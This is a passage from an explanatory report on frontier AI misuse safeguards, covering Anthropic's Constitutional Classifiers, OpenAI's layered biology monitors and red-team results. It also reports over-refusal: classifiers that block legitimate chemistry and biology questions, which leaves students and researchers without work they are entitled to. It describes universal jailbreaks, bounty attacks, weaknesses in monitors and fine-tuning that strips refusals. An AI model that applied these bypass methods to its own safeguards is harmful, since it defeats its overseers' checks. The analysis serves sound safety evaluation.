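The reply is less convincing as a defence of the particular exclusions. One can ask for classifiers that cover chemical weapons without asking for perfect ones. Judging whether a measure is disproportionate requires comparing its burden with the risk it would remove, and Anthropic had said that it could not quantify the risk. It could have said more about the burden. In the public reports, it described the classifiers' extra computing as moderate and said that false alarms would affect only a narrow range of traffic, but it did not estimate the added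 burden of covering chemical weapons from the start.

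## Tests of the classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers

Anthropic's case for releasing Claude Opus 4 depended heavily on its Constitutional Classifiers, the safeguard with the most published test results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the method and its first tests four months before the release.

### From written rules to a blocked answer

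The method starts with the written constitution of prohibited and permitted uses. Sharma and colleagues published an example on chemical weapons. Its prohibited topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and its permitted topics include common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. Including the permitted topics improved robustness by over 40 per cent. A classifier trained on too little harmless chemistry separates it poorly from the harmful kind, so any setting that allows students' questions also lets more attacks through.

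A language model without safety training then wrote questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team expanded this set with paraphrases, translations and known kinds of jailbreak, and mixed in harmless text from contractors. Anthropic can therefore change what the classifiers block by editing the rules and retraining, without first collecting real requests for help with nerve agents.

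The system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and decides whether to block it. After each token (a word or part of a word) that the main model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Training minimises an error, or loss, that for the output classifier has two parts:

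loss = λ × language error + sum of the harm errors at every token

The harm error measures how far the estimate at a token is from the correct label for the whole answer. The language error, weighted by λ, helps the classifier keep its general ability to predict text. Early in training, the estimate is the score at that token alone. The highest score so far in the answer gradually replaces it, because in use a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

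The output classifier also has to stop a harmful answer early enough, since the user has already seen the text generated before that point. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to attack prompts by truncating each blocked answer where the output classifier would have stopped it. Of the truncated answers, 117 were still harmful, or 1.17 per cent of all attempts.

To choose the threshold, the team looked for the settings that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits, such as half a percentage point of extra refusals on one public set of conversations. NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organisation, and choosing this threshold is one of the few places where a developer has to express part of that tolerance as a number.

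### A bounty on a prototype

For the first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 actively took part. Their task was to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons, and each report could earn up to $15,000. An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards and passed answers that scored at least half as high. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), though the team reported the more cautious "over 3,000" in its abstract.

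None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six with at least half as much detail as the unprotected model, but none answered more than five in as much detail as that model. The best tester answered six in that much detail across all of their reports. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers, so their answers were probably less useful than the scores implied. One report seemed to succeed completely, but the team traced it to a deployment error. The output classifier had flagged the answers, but the system sent up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

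The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. The team then built another system with smaller classifiers, a constitution covering only chemical weapons and a much longer list of permitted topics. It cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The system refused an extra 0.38 per cent of 5,000 sampled real conversations, or about 19, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

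People spent thousands of hours attacking a version that refused nearly half of all traffic. The 0.38 per cent figure comes from a different version, which had a tolerable refusal rate and was tested with automated attacks. The two figures therefore don't describe a single safeguard that the team tested.

Success rates also vary with the choice of attacks. Prompts sampled from the bounty succeeded 14 per cent of the time against Claude with safety training but no classifiers, compared with 86 per cent for the generated set. The two tests also graded answers differently. A claim that a classifier blocks 95 per cent of attacks therefore applies only to the attacks tested and the grading method used.

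### The public challenge and the classifiers on Opus 4

Anthropic next held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four took 50 hours on average and that none took less than 33.

These universal jailbreaks had to be reworked for each question. After answering seven questions, the testers needed at least three more hours for the last one. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader, which a real attacker would not have. Novices would find it especially hard to work without that feedback, because they couldn't easily tell a correct answer from a plausible one. The successful answers also scored below the unprotected model's on seven of the eight questions. However, the testers moved on as soon as they passed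 each question, so they might have extracted more detail by continuing.

For the smaller classifiers that went live with Opus 4, Anthropic ran automated tests before release:

| Test of the release candidate | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT, a test of virology knowledge | 72.3% |
| Prompts from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning | 100% |
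| Known jailbreaks applied to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from earlier bounty testing | 98.3% |

The two lowest figures, for WMDP and VCT, are partly to be expected. Both deliberately leave out the most hazardous material, so a classifier with a narrow target should let some of their questions through. The trial prompts are closer to what Anthropic was worried about. The share of past attacks that got through fell from 6.9 per cent with the older system to 1.7 per cent with the new one, but the attackers had been working against an earlier system and had no chance to adapt to the new one.

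Anthropic warned that the results of the human tests might not apply to Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are more robust, and Anthropic also wanted fewer false alarms from the deployed classifiers, which usually means catching fewer attacks. The choice of question also affects the results. In the first bounty, testers submitted four successful reports for the most resistant question and over 30 for the easiest. The public challenge was about chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. Few testers had much practice against classifiers in early 2025, and Anthropic expected attackers to improve.

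The automated comparison suggests that the smaller classifiers were at least not much weaker than the old ones. It can't show how long they would withstand a motivated attacker who had 50 hours to try.

### A cheaper successor

Government testers in the United States and Britain found weaknesses in the early classifiers, which led to patches and a redesign, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

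In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the previous generation's separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with its prompt. This was more robust but took 50 per cent more computing to run. They then added a lighter classifier in front of it, so that the exchange classifier only had to check suspicious exchanges. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more computing rather than causing a refusal, so that stage can be set to flag exchanges more readily.

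In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model computes anyway as it writes:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the model's internal activations at a given token, *w* and *b* are weights that the probe learns in training, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The system smooths the scores over successive tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combined their raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

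Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
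| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design is about 29 times cheaper to run than the previous generation. The widely quoted factor of 40 compares it with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Anthropic says the final design adds roughly 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The reduction in false refusals depends more on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87 per cent, from 0.38 per cent for the chemical-weapons system of early 2025 to 0.05 per cent for the final design. The drop is about a third when measured against the previous-generation system in the same table, and both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

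The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited, despite 1,736 hours of testing. At the previous generation's rate, testers would be expected to find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If finds are independent, there is still about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none at that rate. The systems also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and payments between some rounds. Still, nobody in the final round found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, whereas testers had found four against the previous generation, after 27 hours on average.

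### Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic initially gave up much of this precision with a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology queries blocked (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In NIST's terms, Anthropic came close to avoiding the risk from Fable's use in biology while mitigating the risk from the model as a whole.

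In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution to define exemptions for harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, blocks on biology queries fell by about 85 per cent. Anthropic kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless. The company said that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no catch rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguard became weaker.

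Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has more on cybersecurity, where the model uses the same two-stage design of probe and classifier. The classifiers flagged essentially every example in Anthropic's test set of harmful requests. Outside contractors also attacked the system:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
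- 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 200 questions, half of them harmful and half dual-use. It got useful information on two, both dual-use.

These are good results, though 74 hours is a small fraction of the effort behind the earlier bounties. Anthropic wrote that jailbreaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

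The card also measures what an attacker could accomplish with the classifiers running, which is more informative about risk than the share of prompts blocked. When the cyber classifiers fire, most of Anthropic's products send the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They fired so consistently in the capability tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anthropic concluded that releasing Fable 5.1 gave attackers no additional help over the older model, though this is true only as long as the classifiers keep working.

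Anthropic grades the severity of a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how much effort it takes to turn the method into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A method that works on 5 per cent of prompts could be trivial or critical, depending on these factors. As of September, Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1.

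Fable 5.2 followed in November, again with what Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic reserves for vetted customers, differs from Fable 5.2 only in having looser safeguards.

### 95 true blocks and 4,000 false ones

When attacks are rare, even a classifier with a very low false-alarm rate raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations with a model are harmful (these figures are invented). If the classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of the rest, it blocks 95 harmful conversations and about 4,000 harmless ones.

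| Invented figures | Conversations | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 4,000 | about 995,900 |

Of roughly 4,095 blocks, 95 are correct, or about one in 43. A developer that banned everyone who set off the classifier would mostly ban students and nurses. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.05 per cent, there would be about 500 false alarms, and one block in six would be correct. That would be much better for users and make it far more practical for staff to review the blocks, but most of the people blocked would still be innocent.

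The total number of blocks is also a poor guide to how many attackers there are. If harmful conversations doubled to 200, total blocks would rise by only around 2 per cent, from about 4,095 to 4,190. An ordinary change in traffic, such as the start of the university term, could easily hide that increase.

Classifiers that reduce risk also block some harmless questions, and they do so more often in some subjects than in others. The chemical-weapons classifiers of 2025 added 0.38 per cent to refusals overall, but Sharma and colleagues found that they blocked an extra 3.4 per cent of ordinary users' chemistry questions. They also wrongly blocked 26 per cent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These errors therefore most affect the people with the best reasons to ask about chemistry. Larger classifiers wrongly blocked fewer such questions at the same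 level of robustness, so some of the errors come from using small classifiers that are cheap to run.

Sending a blocked request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable, reduces the harm of each false block. The weaker model is enough for someone who wants help reading a lab result, but not for a researcher who needs the stronger one. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

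### From a block rate to a risk

A classifier is mitigation in NIST's sense because it makes attempts at misuse less likely to succeed. Its block rate measures how well it performs on test prompts, but doesn't measure how much risk remains.

Tests of a classifier's accuracy do not account for traffic that never reaches it. The 133 million contractor exchanges that The Next Web reported on bypassed the blocking classifiers entirely, so no accuracy test would have revealed the gap. If a classifier catches 95 per cent of the attacks it screens, but a fifth of all attacks arrive by a route without it, it catches 76 per cent of all attacks.

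Sharma and colleagues did try to connect their test results to harm, with a model that they describe as illustrative. They assume that making a weapon takes a number of steps, all of which must succeed. With full help from an unprotected model, a novice completes each step 95 per cent of the time. With the classifiers in place, the novice gets full help on 60 per cent of steps and partial help on the rest, where the chance of success is only 50 per cent. The average chance per step is then

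0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The difference compounds with each step. The chance of finishing a 50-step process is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent, without classifiers, and 0.77 to the power of 50, or about 0.0002 per cent, with them. Classifiers therefore reduce the chance by a factor of about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction factor of about 100,000, from simulation. For a ten-step process, the calculated factor is only about eight.

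The result is even more sensitive to the assumption that a novice gets one try at each step. If they can recognise a failure and try once more with the same odds, the chance of success at each step rises to 94.7 per cent with classifiers and 99.75 per cent without. The classifiers then reduce the chance of completing all 50 steps by a factor of about 13 instead of 36,000, even though the block rate is the same. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real novices could probably recover from some errors by asking again.

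## OpenAI's safeguards for models with High biological capability

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. On 17 July 2025, it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI did not know whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, so it applied the safeguards it would require for a model that could.

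OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for these safeguards. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, cut the capability levels to two, High and Critical. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on legal requirements in May, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI was still rating its models High or Critical in November 2026.

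### High, Critical and severe harm

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms. To qualify for tracking, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with existing tools (such as those of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

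Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria for its main list of risks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about these weapons. But NIST warns that a risk is not low just because nobody can measure it, and requiring risks to be measurable could keep such a risk off the main list.

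A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, and the assistance must exceed what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide. A model has Critical capability if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. In general terms, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

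OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, this rule also covers development, and in biology OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In NIST's terms, OpenAI must mitigate the risk from a High model or avoid it by not deploying the model. For a Critical model, avoidance is the default until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

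### How OpenAI decides that safeguards suffice

OpenAI first lists the plausible ways in which a deployment could lead to severe harm. It then chooses safeguards for each, a method of measuring how well each safeguard works, and an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard should reach. Against malicious users, the safeguards have to support at least one of three claims for every plausible known route to harm:

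- Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, for example because it refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring: if the model does help, OpenAI can catch or stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access: the people who can use the model will not misuse it in the way OpenAI fears.

The framework gives example safeguards for each claim. Those for robustness include refusal training and filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and those for monitoring include automatic blocking, human review and bans. OpenAI could test these by measuring how much effort testers need to find a jailbreak, how long it takes to patch one, or how many accounts a tester can open without detection. OpenAI describes these safeguards and tests as illustrative, so a model with High capability need not have any particular safeguard.

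The results go into a Safeguards Report, which must also assess residual risk and note any limitations. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders, reads this report together with one on the model's capabilities. The SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. As at Anthropic, the decisions do not require approval from anyone outside the company.

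This process fits the AI RMF better than Anthropic's seven criteria do in one respect, because every Safeguards Report must assess residual risk. OpenAI's framework also makes leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks", so acceptance is a decision that a particular person makes.

### If a rival releases a model without safeguards

OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to validate that they are. Anthropic's policy has also had a clause on competitors.

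The argument for the clause is that safeguards lose much of their value once an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. In the hypothetical fraud case, half of the fraudsters the classifier stopped moved to an unprotected model. If all of them could switch without difficulty, the classifier would still block legitimate users but protect hardly anybody. OpenAI might then reasonably accept more risk from its own product, because the total risk to the public would barely change.

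However, the conditions are weaker than they look. OpenAI itself assesses whether the overall risk would rise "meaningfully", and several small increases could each be too small to count. It is also very easy to be more protective than a developer with no safeguards. The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, since it would at least give outsiders a chance to object.

Rivals can also affect the decision because the SAG considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI presumably means the conditions above to apply whenever this leads it to relax its requirements. But the SAG could give the baseline some weight in an ordinary judgement of sufficiency, and OpenAI would not necessarily announce it. OpenAI did not mention rivals in its published argument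 for releasing ChatGPT agent.

### ChatGPT agent and its four layers

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model crossed the High threshold. OpenAI's earlier models were already "on the cusp", and the company thought a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold without any one of them looking decisive. When the model was released, Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also said the company lacked such evidence (Fortune, 2025).

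Outside testing produced mixed evidence. SecureBio tested a version of the agent without refusals on ten hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven biosecurity experts who each spent three to five hours with the agent thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for people with laboratory experience. But it also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

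Like Anthropic, OpenAI expected that an attacker would have to ask questions for weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks. It also prepared for experts who want help with known biological threats, although the High threshold is defined by what novices could do.

OpenAI sorted biological content into three classes to decide what to block. Weaponisation covers help with hardly any legitimate use, such as evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. High-risk dual-use content would give real help in designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent, but a vaccine researcher might need the same help. Low-risk dual-use content is general explanations.

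OpenAI first trains the model to refuse all weaponisation requests and to give no detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. A fast topical classifier then checks whether a message concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning monitor, itself a language model, classifies the content and determines whether the user may see it. These two checks cover all the agent's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. As the last layer of protection, automated systems and human reviewers look for accounts to ban, and OpenAI may report extreme cases to the police.

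OpenAI published test results for the first three layers. Recall is the share of relevant content that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Prompts from testers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 87.9% safe answers |
| Trained refusals | Difficult prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe answers |
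| Topical classifier | Sample representing real traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

As a rough estimate, suppose that the layers fail independently and that these rates all apply to the same set of hard prompts. The model answers 12.1 per cent of the prompts unsafely, and the two monitors together catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80 per cent, of those answers. A dangerous answer therefore reaches the user for 2.4 per cent of prompts, or one in 42. An attacker who needed 50 such answers would have to make about 2,100 attempts and could be banned at many points along the way.

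The real figure could be much better or much worse. OpenAI chose difficult test material, so ordinary attempts would succeed less often. But a universal jailbreak makes the layers fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates would not give a valid estimate. The attacks that testers found therefore matter more here than the recall figures.

### What testers got past the layers

OpenAI gave 16 experienced testers, all with biosafety-relevant PhDs, a version of the agent with early safeguards. They sent in 179 submissions, 25 of which reported that the agent had refused too much. Sixteen of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI either patched the problem in each case or decided that its policy allowed the content, but it did not publish how many fell into each group, which makes the result hard to interpret.

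The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. It had access that an ordinary attacker would lack, including the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors and the text of its policies. The institute began with o3 and an older set of safeguards, and the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven, but it had not yet shared the updated system with the institute for further tests, so the published evidence that the patches worked came from OpenAI.

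The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each bypassing some layers of safeguards but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. It still considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

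OpenAI also tried to measure what novices could accomplish with the safeguards running, which is closer to NIST's idea of residual risk than a classifier's recall is. Contractors with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on producing biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
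|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

The data support OpenAI's conclusion that the agent did not have a large effect on the scores, but they do not exclude a moderate one. OpenAI designed the study to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. If the groups are treated as independent, the published intervals for abrin are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. An hour is also very short compared with the weeks or months in OpenAI's threat model.

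To test its enforcement, OpenAI sent two days of the testers' traffic through its normal review process. The system flagged every active tester, and staff banned all of their accounts. This is encouraging, but people paid to attack a model for two days are probably easier to detect than someone who asks one careful question a week.

### The risks OpenAI listed as remaining

OpenAI acknowledged that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after launch. It considered this risk sufficiently minimised because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people looking for them might be banned, and its bug bounty and patching team would deal with any that became public. This argument, like Anthropic's, is weakest against an attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret.

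It also named four smaller risks:

1. Experts disagree about where to draw the line on dual-use biology, so the policy may let some dangerous content through.
2. A user might collect harmless-looking pieces of information over several sessions.
3. Dangerous details might briefly appear in the agent's visible working before the system blocks the final answer.
4. Safety would partly depend on the customers in a planned programme that would give vetted life-science and biodefence users a less restricted version. These users would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI would still block weaponisation.

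Publishing such a list is more than NIST requires, and it lets outsiders examine the reasoning behind each item. On the first item, OpenAI argued that its policy tended to refuse too much, which is plausible given the monitor's low precision. Its reasoning on the second is poor, because it called the risk low on the grounds that novices gained no significant help in the quiz study, and a one-hour quiz can hardly test what someone could piece together over many sessions.

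### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

In August 2025 OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as High in biology and chemistry on the same basis as ChatGPT agent. It also introduced "safe completions", which trains the model to give the most helpful answer the safety policy allows, instead of either helping fully or refusing. This suits dual-use biology, where general explanations are often harmless but detailed protocols are not. Later releases kept the topical classifier and the reasoning monitor as their basic design.

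More than a year later, OpenAI was still applying the High level as a precaution. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model passed the company's indicative thresholds on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI thought that two of those three tests might have become too easy to be informative, and that further laboratory studies with real users could change its conclusion. Astra stayed below the Critical thresholds in biology but reached Critical in cybersecurity.

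By then OpenAI had added a system, first used with GPT-5.6, in which activation classifiers read the model's internal activations, much as Anthropic's linear probe does. If a pattern suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. This lets OpenAI restrict the model for a suspicious user without closing the account.

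The model's own refusals improved considerably. The tests below cover the model without its classifiers and monitors:

| Biology tests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to severe requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Safe answers to dual-use requests | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Severe jailbreak prompts resisted | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |

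The last row exaggerates the improvement, because automated attackers had written those prompts to defeat earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise the attacks. The cheaper models in the same family resisted fewer of the severe prompts (81.3 per cent for GPT-6 Sol and 73.0 per cent for GPT-6 Luna), so they rely more on the outer layers.

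In SecureBio's tests, Astra with safeguards running refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless ones. The answers that got through may have varied a lot in how dangerous they were, but the gap between 82.9 per cent and OpenAI's 99.8 per cent suggests that the result depends heavily on who writes the questions and decides what counts as unsafe.

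The life-science access that OpenAI was planning in 2025 now exists as Trusted Access for Biology Research. OpenAI checks the institution and the intended use, then allows some higher-risk dual-use answers while still monitoring the account and blocking the most dangerous help. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on its specialised life-science model, also covers trust-based access.

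OpenAI published its newest system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. The biological rating is still High, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI added some exploratory tests of biological capability. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one in which the model has to predict which hypotheses unpublished experiments will support.

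The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an outside tester, found that an early variant with the biological classifiers turned off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this fault, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

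The outer layers had therefore made up for a weak inner one, as they should. But a test of the complete product would have given a perfect score despite this weakness. If a jailbreak had later got past the classifiers, the underlying model would have done little to stop it. Testing each layer separately is the only way to find out whether several layers give more protection than one.

### When the weights are public

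Except for the model's own training, all of these safeguards run on OpenAI's computers. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anybody can download. When a user runs gpt-oss on their own computer, their messages don't pass through OpenAI's classifiers, and OpenAI cannot ban that user or patch the copy. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new material, can also remove the model's refusals.

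Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, releasing a model's weights may require a new assessment, and capability tests should include fine-tuning if attackers will be able to do it. A team at OpenAI led by Eric Wallace therefore tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible. For biology, the team used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. The team ran a similar exercise for cybersecurity.

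The maliciously fine-tuned model scored below o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. Its biological capability was at most marginally higher than that of other open-weight models. The SAG concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this fine-tuning, and OpenAI released it.

This is a much better test than checking whether the model refuses, because it measures what the model can do after an attacker has removed the refusals. But scoring below o3 does not put a model far from the High threshold, since less than three weeks earlier OpenAI had described its previous models as on the cusp of High. Under the framework, any single round of testing also gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use and train models. OpenAI can respond to such discoveries by tightening the safeguards on a hosted model, but it had to judge the risk of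 gpt-oss correctly before releasing it.

Before publishing weights, a developer can still choose among NIST's four risk responses. It can avoid the risk by keeping the weights private, or mitigate it by removing dangerous material from the training data, as OpenAI did to some extent with gpt-oss. Licence terms can transfer some legal responsibility to users, but they will not deter terrorists.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has mostly accepted whatever risk remains. It can stop distributing the model and release a safer successor, but the old copies still work, so it can no longer meet MANAGE 2.4, which covers the ability to switch a system off. Others, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, then have to carry out and pay for any further mitigation.

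### How much is "sufficiently"?

OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" only requires making a risk small enough, so it may be no stricter than NIST's condition that an organisation stop until it can sufficiently manage an unacceptable risk, although it sounds stricter. Neither document specifies how small the risk must be. OpenAI defines how severe a harm must be for its framework to apply, but doesn't give the probability of such harm that it would tolerate.

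AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called version 2 of the framework clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified". The post's main complaint about the safeguards was that OpenAI generally set no level of assurance for them, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *ChatGPT Agent*, a post about the agent's evaluations and safeguards, argued that a claim to have met the security requirements for High models was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

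OpenAI's case for relying on judgement is stronger than these criticisms suggest. Many safeguard techniques still need research, and a fixed test can become useless within a year or two, as some of the biology tests for Astra apparently did. Recall figures also depend on how hard the test set is, so a rule requiring 95 per cent recall would reward a developer for choosing easy cases. OpenAI used to judge safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, but dropped that method as flawed. A committee that weighs all the evidence can notice and discount a bad test, whereas a numerical rule would still apply.

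But the need for judgement doesn't explain why OpenAI keeps so much of the standard private. The framework already requires the company to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so it should have numbers to publish. For ChatGPT agent it published one, a minimum recall of 95 per cent for the topical classifier, which mainly determines what is passed to the next layer. It published no minimum for the reasoning monitor, though it evidently accepted 83.8 per cent, and it did not disclose the risk thresholds that 16 of the testers' submissions exceeded. Outsiders could learn a good deal about OpenAI's risk tolerance from those thresholds, and publishing them would give very little help to anyone trying to build a weapon.

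## Usage monitoring and account bans: two cases of detected misuse

When OpenAI releases a High-capability model, one claim it can rely on is that it will catch a misuser before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also includes a monitoring criterion. Two cases from 2025 show what can happen when monitoring detects real misuse. In June, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who, eight months later, killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. In September, Anthropic discovered that a group of spies was using Claude to break into other organisations' networks, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

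### From a flag to a ban

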